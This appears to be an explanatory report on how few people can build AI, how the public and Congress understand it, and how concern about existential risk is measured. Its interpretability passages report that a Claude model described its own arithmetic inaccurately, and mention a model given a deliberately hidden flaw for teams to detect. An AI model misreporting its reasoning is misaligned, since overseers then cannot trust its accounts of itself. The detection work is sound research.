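# Who understands AI and who worries about extinction: the numbers, and how they shape public debate and policy

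## What does it mean to understand AI, or to focus on existential risk?

People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) often claim that only a few people understand it, and that even fewer pay attention to the risk that it could end humanity. The best-known version of this claim dates from June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in his essay series *SITUATIONAL AWARENESS* (2024) that perhaps "a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs" had what he called situational awareness. He counted himself among them, having recently left OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, where he worked on a team that studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Axios repeated the "few hundred people" line for a general readership the same month in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). According to The Straits Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner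 and why is Wall Street watching?*, the series gained traction among investors, researchers and policymakers in Silicon Valley and Washington.

In the closing essay, *V. Parting Thoughts*, he described the few hundred as the people "who realize what's about to hit us", by which he meant a particular sequence of events. He called artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches skilled people at most intellectual work, "strikingly plausible" by 2027. AI systems would then automate AI research, and superintelligence would follow before the end of the decade. In *Situational Awareness*, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who knew him from OpenAI, took the main point to be that the world had not come close to "pricing in" all this, the way share prices reflect news. By that standard, situational awareness depends on expecting these events rather than on technical skill, so an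 engineer who trains models for a living but expects slow progress lacks it.

Aschenbrenner didn't use fear of extinction as his test of who understands AI either. He credited the "doomers" with foresight, but he called their thinking ossified and rejected both "99% odds of doom" and calls for an indefinite pause. He thought the dangers were real and manageable. His sentence about how few people understand AI, the most quoted on the subject, is therefore about how few shared his forecast.

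Nobody can check the figure, because Aschenbrenner gave no test for deciding who belongs in the count. The number seems to come from his own acquaintance. He wrote that he probably knew, or was one step removed from, everyone who could plausibly run a government AGI project, and he listed San Francisco gossip among his materials. He could easily have missed a researcher in Beijing or Toronto who had privately reached the same forecast. The word "realize" also implies that the forecast is true, which was still an open question in June 2024. Aschenbrenner himself conceded that whether his group was right about the next few years "remains to be seen". His count also does not distinguish people who had never heard the argument from people who had heard it and thought it wrong.

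That difference had become hard to ignore by late 2026. Aschenbrenner, who by then had founded a hedge fund, wrote in a letter to its investors that "the gap between the AI labs and the markets is the widest since ChatGPT". Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's letter is wacky—and important* describes investors poring over the letter. Mint's *From Nvidia to gold, why this 25-year-old investor sees a $500 trillion wealth wipeout coming* reports that it ran to 167 pages and reached the fund's investors on 24 November. Shares in one little-known computing provider that he favoured rose by more than half within days. Many of the investors who didn't share his view of the labs must have known about it. He also has a stake in that view, since Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one of the fund's largest bets and his wife is chief of staff to its head. This doesn't show that he is wrong,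 but it is a reason to want a measure of understanding that doesn't depend on agreeing with him.

### How developers make a language model

Machine learning means building software by fitting a model to data instead of writing its rules by hand. A payroll program, by contrast, deducts the right tax because a programmer typed in the tax rule. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a network of simple calculating units joined by connections, whose strengths are numbers called weights. The network takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The weights start out random, so the probabilities are useless at first.

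Developers then collect and clean an immense amount of text and run the network over it. At each step, a training algorithm compares the network's probabilities with the word that actually follows. The usual measure of error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the right word. If the text is "The capital of France is" and the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2, the error is 1.61. The algorithm calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, and adjusts the weight in that direction. If "Paris" later gets a probability of 0.5, the error falls to 0.69, without a programmer having entered any facts about France. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, developers of leading models repeat this process over billions or trillions of examples,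 for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

This stage produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but unreliable at doing what a user wants. Developers therefore train it further, using examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make highly scored outputs more likely. The scores come from human preferences or, for mathematics and code, from automatic checks of whether the answer is right. Developers then build the model into a product with a chat window, content filters and web access. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around the model GPT-5.

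*Lessons From Microgpt* (2026) describes a Python script by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, that trains and runs a small model of this type in only about 200 lines. Karpathy calls it the complete algorithm and says "everything else is just efficiency". A competent programmer could read the whole script in an afternoon and still not know whether a large model trained on the same principle will flatter its users or do arithmetic correctly. The script determines how the model learns, but the model's later behaviour depends on its weights, which come from training and are not written by anyone.

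Researchers can partly read the weights after training. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers looked inside a Claude model as it added 36 and 59, and found two calculations running in parallel, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its last digit. When they asked the model how it had got 95, it instead described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. They also found that the model planned its rhymes ahead, though they had set out to show that it didn't. Even on these short prompts, the method captured only a fraction of the computation and took a few hours of human effort per prompt. Anthropic wrote in March 2025 that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do".

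People easily confuse two meanings of "understand". Those who say that nobody understands AI usually mean that nobody knows why a trained model produces the outputs it does, and this is largely true of its developers too. When people say that few understand AI, they mean that few know how to make and run such models. Only this second kind of knowledge comes in degrees that researchers can use to group and count people.

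### Four levels of understanding

The lowest degree of understanding is being able to use an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that almost a billion people, roughly one in eight worldwide, did so by the start of 2026. Regular users learn, for instance, which questions tend to produce invented facts, but they can use a system for years without learning how it was made.

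The next level of understanding is knowing in outline how AI works. A developer fits the model to data, the model produces text piece by piece from probabilities, and nobody wrote its replies. This takes perhaps ten minutes to explain. No line of code is responsible for a harmful answer, so the company has to retrain the model or put a filter around it, but someone who doesn't know how the model works may suppose the company can look up the line and delete it.

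Being able to build or modify a model is a much rarer skill, though it now costs far less to start. Fortune (2025) reported on another Karpathy project, nanochat, which lets anyone with a single server of graphics chips and about $100 build a small chatbot that answers simple questions and writes stories. Researchers have also fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by a stronger model. This makes it hard to decide whom to count. A hobbyist who runs Karpathy's script without understanding it has, in a sense, built a model, but knows no more than the ten-minute outline. Counts based on job titles, degrees or published papers each include a different set of people.

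Being able to train a frontier model, one of the most capable general models at a given time, is a different kind of ability because it depends as much on money and organisation as on knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), a newsletter on the state of AI in the second quarter of 2026, puts it at billions, and says that only five companies have been able to spend that much and that three of them have little to show for it. The two estimates probably cover different things, and the count of five depends on a strict definition of the cutting edge, since the safety report names a dozen general-purpose language systems, each from a different developer. By either estimate, training a frontier model takes a company. No one person cleans the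 data, runs the chips, designs the training and tests the result, so anyone counting the people who "can train a frontier model" has to decide how many of those on the project to include.

Secrecy also keeps that group small. The same safety report finds that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop, safeguard and test most advanced models, especially those that companies use only internally. A professor who has taught AI for twenty years may still not know how a current model was built, because the company has not published the details. If companies disclosed more, some people would join the group without learning any new mathematics.

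### Four levels of concern

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future, and it includes loss of control to AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes loss of control as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside of anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Extinction-level risk is narrower and covers only humanity dying out. Someone who expects people to live on under machines they can no longer overrule sees an existential risk but not extinction, so their answer to a poll may depend on which of the two the question names.

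People can tell a pollster that they worry about existential risk from AI in a few seconds, without committing to anything, and they may not think about it at any other time. Ranking the risk above other problems takes more concern, because they must weigh it against prices, health care, crime and war. This ranking reflects the issue's salience, which is how much it matters to someone compared with other issues, as distinct from their opinion on it. Someone can sincerely believe that AI might kill everyone while the issue has very little salience for them, perhaps because the date seems far off or because there seems to be nothing to do about it.

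Some people go further and act on the concern politically, by writing to a representative, giving money to a campaign, joining a protest or changing their vote. Some work on the problem full time, mostly in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems. People who show these later forms of concern do not always show the earlier ones. For example, an engineer may take a safety job because it is interesting and well paid, and still tell a pollster that housing is the country's biggest problem.

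The policy agenda is the short list of problems that officials are seriously dealing with at a given time. Public salience can push a problem onto that list, but so can a few people with access to a minister, even when most voters are focused on other issues. A problem can also stay off the list for years even though most voters, when asked, agree that it is serious.

### How "few" and "most" can both be true

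The table below uses an invented population of 1,000 adults to show the logic. The figures are not estimates. In the rows on understanding, each level includes everyone who reaches a higher one.

| Understanding of AI | People | Concern about existential risk | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use an AI system | 600 | Agree, when asked, that the risk is real | 550 |
| Know in outline how it works | 150 | Rank it above other problems | 40 |
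| Can build or modify a model | 5 | Have acted on it politically | 8 |
| Can train a frontier model | 0 | Work on it full time | 0 |

In this population, 550 of 1,000 people are concerned about existential risk if concern means agreeing that the risk is real, but only 8 are if it means having done something about it. Similarly, most people have first-hand experience of AI, but very few understand it. Combining the two columns can also produce accurate statements that seem to conflict. Suppose that 3 of the 5 people who can build a model are among the 550 who agree that the risk is real. Then most people with technical skill take the risk seriously, but 547 of the 550 people who take it seriously have no technical skill. An advocate will quote the first finding and a sceptic the second, and both will be accurate.

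If one adult in 100,000 works full time on the risk, a country of 100 million adults has 1,000 such people, enough to fill several research institutes. But only about one in a hundred polls of 1,000 people would include any of them. Polls can therefore measure agreement and ranking, but finding out how many people do the work requires counting staff at organisations. Polls are least reliable for small groups in between. If the true figure is 8 in 1,000, another 8 respondents who tick a box carelessly are enough to double the estimate. The headcounts of people in AI safety and the polls of 2026 come from these two separate methods, so a tiny headcount does not contradict a large share in a poll.

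The numbers also differ by country and by date. One person in eight worldwide uses AI, but adoption is uneven enough that using it can be ordinary in one country and rare in another. Dates matter more here than in most subjects because few of the almost one billion users had started before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Pollsters who asked about the dangers of AI before then were asking most respondents about something they had never tried.

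## How many people have the technical knowledge to build AI systems?

Published estimates of how many people can build AI systems range from a couple of hundred to more than 700,000, mostly because they define "build" differently. The lowest figures are for people who could lead the training of a frontier model, and the highest are for anyone whose CV or website shows some skill in machine learning. Almost all the estimates come from companies that sell AI products, recruit AI staff or trade in data about them, so each company's counting method matters as much as its result.

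### The first counts, 2017 to 2020

In October 2017 the New York Times reported that fewer than 10,000 people worldwide had the skills for serious AI research, a figure it credited to Element AI, a start-up in Montreal (quoted in Slashdot's *Tech Giants Are Paying Huge Salaries For Scarce AI Talent*). Journalists and recruiting firms repeated the number widely, although it wasn't clear where it came from. According to IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?* (2018), the company later explained that it had searched only for people active at academic AI conferences over the previous seven years. That would have excluded, for example, an engineer who had built a bank's fraud detector but never presented a paper.

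That December, a study by the Chinese internet company Tencent put the total far higher, at 200,000 to 300,000 people, because it included industry practitioners as well as researchers. According to the South China Morning Post's *China’s AI dreams stymied by shortage of talent*, Tencent wrote the study with a recruitment website and estimated that about a third of these people were at 367 universities. The study also estimated that fewer than 1,000 people could steer the direction of AI research. Slashdot's *Tencent Says There Are Only 300,000 AI Engineers Worldwide* quotes a press report that called the figures "unavoidably speculative" and found little detail on how Tencent had reached them.

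Element AI published a new estimate in February 2018, this time with a method. It searched LinkedIn for people who had a PhD, mentioned technical terms such as deep learning or computer vision, and listed coding tools such as Python or TensorFlow. It found about 22,000, of whom some 3,000 were looking for work. The search also limited the date of the PhD, and when the company dropped that limit, the count rose to as many as 90,000. Press accounts disagree about the limit. IndustryWeek says the PhD had to date from 2015 or later, whereas BetaKit's *Element AI global talent report finds Canada has third-largest concentration* says no later than 2015, so that candidates would have some work experience.

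Element AI had a commercial reason to make talent look rare, as IndustryWeek pointed out, because companies that can't hire their own experts are its natural customers. Its chief executive said he wanted to push governments and universities to train more people. Diffbot, a Silicon Valley company that sells data gathered from the web, had the opposite incentive, because a large count advertised its database. In late 2018 it announced that it had found 720,325 people with machine learning skills. Xconomy's *Diffbot’s A.I. Engine Draws Global Map of Machine Learning Expertise* explains that the company's software read CVs, university directories, papers and code-sharing sites in several languages, and didn't require people to have a PhD to be counted.

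Growth figures from these years are just as sensitive to method. Element AI (2019) reported that the number of self-described AI specialists online had risen from 22,064 to 36,524 in about a year. Some of that 66% increase must come from people adding a fashionable phrase to their profiles. VentureBeat's *Global AI talent pool is growing but there's still a shortage* (2019) gives the company's count of authors at leading conferences as 22,400 for 2018. The previous report had found about 5,000 publishing researchers, less than a quarter as many, but it covered three conferences, while the new one covered 21. On a consistent basis, the number of authors rose by 19%. Element AI (2020) changed its method again, to job roles on social media and papers in an online repository, so its three annual reports don't form a consistent series.

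### Counts for 2025

The broadest recent count is in the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical review from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. The count comes from Zeki, a company that identifies people by what they have produced, such as research papers, data sets and models. Zeki found 220,520 of these "authors and inventors" in the United States in 2025, 50,460 in India, 48,520 in Germany and 34,370 in the United Kingdom. The total for the 21 countries in the report's chart is about 523,000. These people make up roughly one in 1,540 residents of the United States and about one in 900 in Switzerland, which has the highest rate.

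The largest omission from Zeki's data is China. The figures for the rest of East Asia also look too low. Zeki finds only 6,280 people in Japan, fewer than half its total for the Netherlands, although Japan has nearly seven times as many inhabitants. It finds only 5,960 in South Korea, yet the same report shows South Korea leading the world in AI patents per head. The search probably misses a lot of work that isn't in English, a bias Element AI acknowledged in its own data in 2018. But the total also includes many people who use machine learning to study something else and may never have trained a language model, since healthcare and bioinformatics is one of the most common specialities.

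Zeki's 2025 figure for the United States is almost identical to the 221,592 that Diffbot found there in 2018. The number of people working on AI grew in those seven years, but the two companies counted different groups, and the difference in definition happened to cancel out the growth. MacroPolo's *The Talent*, part of the think tank's study of AI in China, makes the related criticism that most such counts cover a single moment and ignore differences in skill.

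About 194,000 of the 523,000 people have a PhD, based on each country's share of PhD holders. The share ranges from 51% in the United Kingdom to 18% in Brazil, and is 42% in the United States. Most of the Americans in the data have therefore produced recognised AI work without a PhD, and Element AI's 2018 LinkedIn search would have missed them.

Conferences provide another measure. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, received 21,575 submissions in 2025 and accepted 5,290. IntuitionLabs, citing the organisers' fact sheet, puts the number of registrants at about 26,382, more than the number of authors Element AI counted at 21 conferences in 2018. The comparison is loose because registrants include people who came to learn or recruit, while many of those who wrote the 16,285 rejected papers presumably did not attend. The number of people can't be calculated directly from submissions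 either, since most papers have several authors and many authors submit several papers.

Conference lists are also least reliable for counting the people who build the most advanced models. Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, training data or training time of several of their largest models. An engineer at one of these companies may have spent three years on frontier models without publishing anything about them.

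### Naveen Rao's "couple hundred people"

The best-known estimate for this top group comes from Naveen Rao, who founded the AI company MosaicML and sold it to Databricks, a data management firm, for $1.3 billion. Databricks had no trouble finding software engineers, but it also wanted people who had trained a large language model from scratch or could help with problems such as hallucinations (answers that a model makes up). Rao thought there might be only a couple of hundred qualified candidates of this kind. He gave the estimate to the Wall Street Journal for an article about pay, which *The Fight for AI Talent* (Robert-Nicoud, 2024) identifies as Katherine Bindley's piece of 27 March 2024. Slashdot's *The AI Boom is Sending Silicon Valley's Talent Wars To New Extremes* (2024) reproduces the passage.

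This was an executive's guess, made in a remark about a shortage of the people he was trying to hire. The passage gives no source for the number and paraphrases Rao instead of quoting him. A week later Sloan (2024), in *‘Craziest talent war I’ve ever seen’*, repeated it for Fortune as "only a couple hundred people in the world". Blaze Media's *Just hundreds of people control Earth's future. What do they want?* then printed Sloan's paraphrase in quotation marks, as if Rao had said it. It also narrowed the skill to training "cutting-edge models", although Rao had included people who could help fix hallucinations.

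Rao agreed to a looser figure in December 2024. In The Verge's *The AI talent wars are just getting started*, the interviewer asked whether he would put the number of researchers who can build a new frontier model under 1,000, and he answered "Yeah". He added that finding a top researcher was "like looking for LeBron James".

Estimates of the elite barely change, partly because the elite is defined by rank, just as the best few hundred basketball players remain a few hundred however many people learn to play. Tencent's 2017 figure was also "fewer than 1,000", when the field was much smaller. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* still described a small group of researchers earning extraordinary sums and moving between a few closely connected companies. Their pay is good evidence that employers consider them hard to replace, but weaker evidence about how many others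 could do the same work given the chips and the budget.

### A low and a high estimate

The number of people who could lead the training of a frontier model, or a major part of it, is roughly *d* × *p* × *m*, where *d* is the number of developers that have trained one, *p* is the number of such people at each developer, and *m* is a multiplier that accounts for people who have the experience but now work elsewhere. This calculation is more useful than another guess because it shows which factors are uncertain.

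The low case is the five companies that have been able to pay for a cutting-edge model, on the strict view in the newsletter *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*. The high case is the twelve developers of the 33 models that probably took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, according to a database kept by the research institute Epoch AI.

The number of people per developer is harder to estimate. The low value is 14, because the paper on Meta's first LLaMA model had 14 authors, according to Blaze Media. The high value of 300 is an assumption that allows for the engineers who keep the chips running, prepare the data and test the result. Rao told The Verge that scaling up a model takes infrastructure talent, which he did not regard as AI talent "per se", so he would presumably have left out many of these engineers.

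By 2025, 11 of the 14 researchers on the LLaMA paper had left Meta, taking their experience with them. Many people who leave a developer join another of the twelve, so the calculation already includes them. The high case adds half as many again to account for those who don't.

| | Low case | High case | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers (*d*) | 5 | 12 | 2.4 |
| People per developer (*p*) | 14 | 300 | 21 |
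| Allowance for leavers (*m*) | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 70 | 5,400 | 77 |

The low estimate is 70 people. Raising only the number of developers increases it to 168, adding only the people who have left increases it to 105, and raising only the number of people counted per developer increases it to 1,500. The estimate therefore depends by far the most on who at each developer should be counted, which better data would only partly settle. Both of Rao's figures fall within the range.

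A count of all technical staff would be higher still. If each of the twelve developers employed 1,000 researchers and engineers, for example, the total would be 12,000, excluding former staff. This is still fewer than two in every million people worldwide, so the claim that very few people can build a frontier model holds for any reasonable choice of numbers. It is a much weaker claim if it covers AI systems of any kind, because half a million people in 21 countries have produced AI research or software.

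### Which companies and countries have the expertise

Companies have almost completely replaced universities as the source of important AI models. Stanford HAI, using Epoch AI's list of notable models, found that industry produced 87 of the 95 from 2025. Academia produced one on its own and helped produce five more. OpenAI accounted for 19, Google for 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba for 11, together 44% of the total. Epoch's staff choose the models by hand, based on technical advances, historical significance and citations, so the list leaves out a great deal of smaller work.

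The 33 largest models on Epoch's list are even more concentrated. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic trained 19 of them. Seven of the twelve developers are American and three are Chinese, with one each in France (Mistral) and Saudi Arabia (Aramco). The newest entries date from mid-2025, so the list has surely grown.

Many of the entries are also estimates. When a developer doesn't say enough about how it trained a language model, Epoch AI usually infers the amount of computing from the model's scores on standard tests. Its researchers tried this method on models whose true figure they knew, and it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations for an Alibaba model that took 7.9 × 10²⁴, which put the model on the wrong side of the threshold. Epoch lists another 22 models that it can't confidently place on either side.

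Even with perfect data, a threshold in operations would measure spending better than knowledge. Neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, has a model among the 33. Yet in early 2025 DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American systems and, according to Blaze Media, used about a tenth of its competitors' computing power. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, achieves results comparable to xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. The people behind these models clearly know how to build capable systems, but a count of the biggest spenders leaves them out.

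The United States leads in notable AI models, while China leads in research. The United States produced 50 of the notable models in 2025, China 30 and South Korea 5. China has the most publications and the largest share of citations, and it produced 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021. According to OpenGov Asia, Element AI counted 22,400 conference authors in 2018, including 10,295 in the United States and 2,525 in China. Part of the apparent shift toward China may come from Element AI's reliance on Western sources, but the growth between 2021 and 2024 appears within a single data series. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. The country still has more AI researchers and developers than any other in Zeki's data, which again exclude China.

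### How well developers understand their own models

Even the few thousand most expert people in these counts cannot fully explain why their models act as they do. When a model summarises a financial document, for example, nobody can say precisely why it occasionally makes a mistake in an otherwise accurate text. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that developers do not fully understand their models, and that they are right to be concerned.

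Amodei described progress in interpretability, the research that examines a model's internal activity. His company's researchers had found more than 30 million "features", patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, in a medium-sized Claude model, though he suspected that even a small model contains a billion or more. In another experiment, one team deliberately gave a model a hidden flaw, and several of the other teams worked out what was wrong, some with the help of interpretability tools. Amodei aimed for these methods to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, but he worried that very powerful systems might arrive first.

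Researchers had not reached that goal by October 2026. They could identify individual concepts in a model and strengthen or suppress them, but they could only partly explain how a leading model arrives at its answers, as with Anthropic's tracing of addition. Finding a planted flaw is also easier than ruling out flaws that nobody planted, because the teams in the experiment knew there was something to find.

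Researchers outside the companies have less access to the models. The methods that Amodei described require a model's weights, but the most common way to release a notable model in 2025 was through an online interface that accepts prompts and returns answers. Stanford HAI found that 45 of 95 notable models were released this way, and that developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95. A university specialist in interpretability can therefore know the methods as well as anyone at OpenAI and still be unable to apply them to OpenAI's best model.

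Skill in building models does not guarantee good forecasts about them either. Rao had built and sold a company that trained language models, so almost any count of experts would include him. In the December 2024 interview, he told The Verge that AI companies were catching up with one another so quickly because "the rate of improvement has essentially stopped", though he also admitted that people in the field were "all kind of groping in the dark". The models released over the next two years proved him wrong about the rate of improvement.

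## What do the public and lawmakers know about how AI works?

Most American adults know what a chatbot is for, but only about three in ten can pick the right description of how it produces an answer. Two surveys, in 2023 and 2025, found nearly the same share using different questions.

The Searchlight Institute, a Washington think tank, ran the later survey of 2,301 adults in August 2025 with the pollster Tavern Research and released the data. Mishra (2026) analysed the data in *How do people think AI works?* and found that 86% knew that chatbots write and answer questions in text, but far fewer knew what the system does when it replies to a prompt. The earlier figure comes from a quiz that the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, gave to 5,101 adults in May 2023 (Sidoti and Vogels, 2023, *What Americans Know About AI, Cybersecurity and Big Tech*). The table pairs the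 most similar answers from the two surveys.

| Pew, May 2023 | % | Searchlight, August 2025 | % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creates a response from word patterns it learned from internet text (correct) | 32 | Guesses what words should come next from patterns it learned (correct) | 28 |
| Searches the internet and summarises the top results | 9 | Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45 |
| Plugs keywords into a pre-written response | 4 | Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21 |
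| Randomly generates sentences from the question's keywords | 3 | A human in the background writes each answer | 6 |
| Not sure | 53 | | |

Pew told people to select "Not sure" if they didn't know, and more than half did. Two-thirds of those who chose an answer got it right. The Searchlight shares add up to 100%, so its respondents apparently had to choose an answer. Many of the 45% who chose the database might have told Pew they weren't sure. But Searchlight's respondents weren't choosing at random. If everyone had ruled out the hidden human and guessed randomly among the other three answers, about 33% would have chosen the correct one, more than actually did. The database is a natural guess for anyone used to search engines.

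The "looking up" answer is also more reasonable than it seems, because many chatbots could search the web by August 2025. The underlying model still composes the reply piece by piece, but respondents who had seen the product look something up and show links under its answer might well prefer "looking up" to "guessing". Because the wording differed, the drop from 32% to 28% is not evidence that the public learned or forgot anything in those two years.

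Searchlight also asked how AI learns to write, which matters more for the debate about risk. Among adults, 39% correctly said that it read huge amounts of text, but 33% said that programmers wrote down rules for how to write. The second group thinks of a chatbot as ordinary software, but machine learning works differently. About half (51%) knew that "hallucination" refers to a system making things up, while 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind.

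Using chatbots doesn't seem to teach people much about them. Only 27% of regular users knew how a chatbot produces its replies, about the same as everyone else, and 49% of users knew about hallucinations, compared with 52% of non-users. Frequent users did better on how AI learns, however. Education and age matter more. In Pew's quiz, 49% of college graduates knew how language models answer, compared with 17% of people with no more than a high school diploma, as did 45% of adults under 30 but only 15% of those 65 and over. Men (41%) outscored women (23%), although some of that gap may be because men were more willing to guess than to choose "Not sure".

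Both surveys could overstate how much the public knows about AI. Pew recruits its panel at random, but after refusals and dropouts at every stage, the cumulative response rate for its quiz was 3%. Non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who don't, could therefore be large. Pew adjusts for age, education, internet use and many other factors, but it can't fully adjust for curiosity, and curious people are probably both more likely to join panels and more knowledgeable about ChatGPT.

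### Why people rate their own knowledge higher

In March 2026, 14% of US adults said they knew a great deal about AI, and another 31% said they knew a good amount (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). The combined 45% is well above the share who could describe how a chatbot produces its answers. The total was 47% in April 2025, so people's confidence in their own knowledge did not rise during a year of heavy news coverage. According to Stanford HAI, over half of the 23,216 adults whom the polling company Ipsos surveyed in 30 countries in spring 2025 said they had a good understanding of what AI is.

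Awareness, by contrast, has risen a lot. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 48% of US adults had heard or read a lot about AI in February 2026, up from 26% in 2022. Its questions covered exposure, use and confidence, but didn't test knowledge of how AI works. About half of adults didn't use chatbots. Among those who did, more than four in five were at least somewhat confident in their ability to use them.

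Psychologists call this kind of gap the illusion of explanatory depth. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who named it in a 2002 paper, asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out step by step how each one works, and then to rate themselves again. Their ratings fell the second time. People had mistaken familiarity with a device, and the ability to use it, for an understanding of how it works. The effect was much weaker for facts such as the capitals of countries, probably because people find out at once whether they can name a capital.

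Chatbots could plausibly create the same illusion because they are easy to use and fluently explain anything, including themselves. The polls fit this account. When Quinnipiac asked a general question, 45% claimed good knowledge, but when Pew asked a specific one, 53% said they weren't sure. This doesn't prove the illusion, since the pollsters questioned different people three years apart, and neither asked people to explain how AI works and then rate their knowledge again. The 45% may also have judged their knowledge correctly, because Quinnipiac introduced AI as technology that does tasks humans typically do, such as creating text and images, and a person can know a good amount about what AI does without knowing how it does it.

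Self-ratings can mislead researchers as well as respondents. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, tested US adults' knowledge of AI and asked them to rate it themselves. High scorers on the test were more willing to accept that the risks are real and wanted heavy regulation. People who called themselves advanced or expert, used AI often or worked in the technology industry had views closer to those of the low scorers, and were more open to the companies having a say. The institute has an interest in showing that knowledge leads people to its position, and it chose the questions that determined who counted as knowledgeable. Still, a pollster who sorted the same people by self-rating would have reached nearly the opposite conclusion about what informed people think.

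### Who wants to use AI, and who thinks it has a mind

In seven studies, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) mostly found that people who know less about AI want to use it more, as their title says: *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*. They had first asked four groups what they expected, and between 64% and 74% of each predicted the opposite. All 36 senior executives they surveyed at a European insurer said they would aim AI products at more knowledgeable customers.

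One of them gave 234 undergraduates a 25-question test on AI and asked whether they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, on a scale from not using it at all (1) to submitting its text unchanged (5). Each extra correct answer was associated with a drop of 0.05 points, so a student with ten more correct answers would average half a point lower, a modest difference. More than 40% of the students failed a check on whether they were reading the questions, but leaving them out didn't change the result's statistical significance. Larger studies of adults also linked knowing less about AI to using AI tools more often over the previous six months and to preferring AI over a human for a task.

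Tully and her co-authors attribute the pattern to a sense of magic. Someone who knows little about AI sees it predict whether a joke is funny, supposes that this takes a sense of humour, and feels awe. Someone who knows about pattern matching is less impressed. If this explanation is right, the pattern should disappear for tasks that don't seem to need human traits. Their final study, with 1,006 participants, tested this. People with lower scores were keener on AI for tasks that seemed to need such traits, but people with higher scores were keener on it for the other tasks.

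This is the best evidence for the explanation. The weakest part of the paper is its comparison of 27 countries, in which doubling a country's score for AI "literacy" was associated with a drop of about six percentage points in favourable views of AI. The score combines job titles, coursework and programming activity, so it describes a country's specialists better than its ordinary citizens. Also, none of the studies tested whether teaching people about AI reduces their enthusiasm for it.

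In a study of 1,000 people, Tully and colleagues found that those who scored low on AI literacy were more afraid of AI's impact on humanity and thought it less capable, yet were more interested in AI products. High usage in a population is therefore weak evidence of how safe people feel, though the study looked at consumers and not at what specialists think about extinction.

Estimates of how many people think chatbots have minds vary with the question. Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions* reports that 37% of respondents said their main AI assistant probably or definitely has intentions, 47% said it doesn't, and 16% weren't sure. Only 353 of the 1,519 people in Verasight's *2025 August AI Survey* (2025) answered the question, so the margin of error is almost seven points. People also use the word "intentions" loosely, as when they say that a chess program intends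 to take their queen.

In a study published in 2024, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 US adults about consciousness in ChatGPT. About two-thirds thought it at least possible that ChatGPT has some subjective experience. That figure counts everyone who rated it above the lowest point on the scale, including many who merely declined to rule it out. People who used ChatGPT more gave it higher ratings.

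### What lawmakers know, and whom they can ask

There are no Pew quiz results for members of Congress, so the evidence about what they know is indirect and comes from their degrees, their earlier jobs and the advice available to them. Few of the 535 members have formal training in computing. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who ran a video-game company, has a master's degree in AI. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has a degree in computer science, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, began a master's programme in machine learning in his seventies. House leaders picked Obernolte and Lieu to run the chamber's AI task force in 2024, so the few members with training have had disproportionate influence.

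The share of AI specialists may be no lower in Congress than in the country as a whole. Zeki counts one AI author or inventor for every 1,540 US residents, and at that rate the expected number among the 535 members of Congress is about 0.35. The comparison is rough, because having a degree is different from having published a model or paper, but Congress was never likely to have many AI specialists.

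A legislature can make up for gaps in its members' knowledge by employing people who know what to ask. Congress did this through the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and stopped funding in 1995. The office had roughly 140 permanent staff in its last years and produced about 750 studies in total. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw its work. Its reports usually set out options for Congress instead of recommending one. The new Republican majority closed it to save about $22 million a year, and critics also complained that its studies took too long to be useful in votes.

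When the office closed, Congress lost a staff who answered to both parties and could spend a year or more studying a technology before there was a bill or a scandal. Congress still had the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members on request, and its auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office. The auditor took over part of the closed office's work, experimenting with technology assessments from 2002 and setting up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. It has since written about generative AI. Members also rely on company lobbyists, think tanks, and fellows whom outside groups pay to work in congressional offices. The 1972 law is still in force, so Congress could reopen the office just by funding it.

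The British Parliament set up the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology in 1989 and still has it. The office is far smaller than the American one was, and it is best known for short briefings that outside experts review. It gives lawmakers a permanent source of neutral advice at little cost, though they don't have to read it.

### Can people judge a risk they can't explain?

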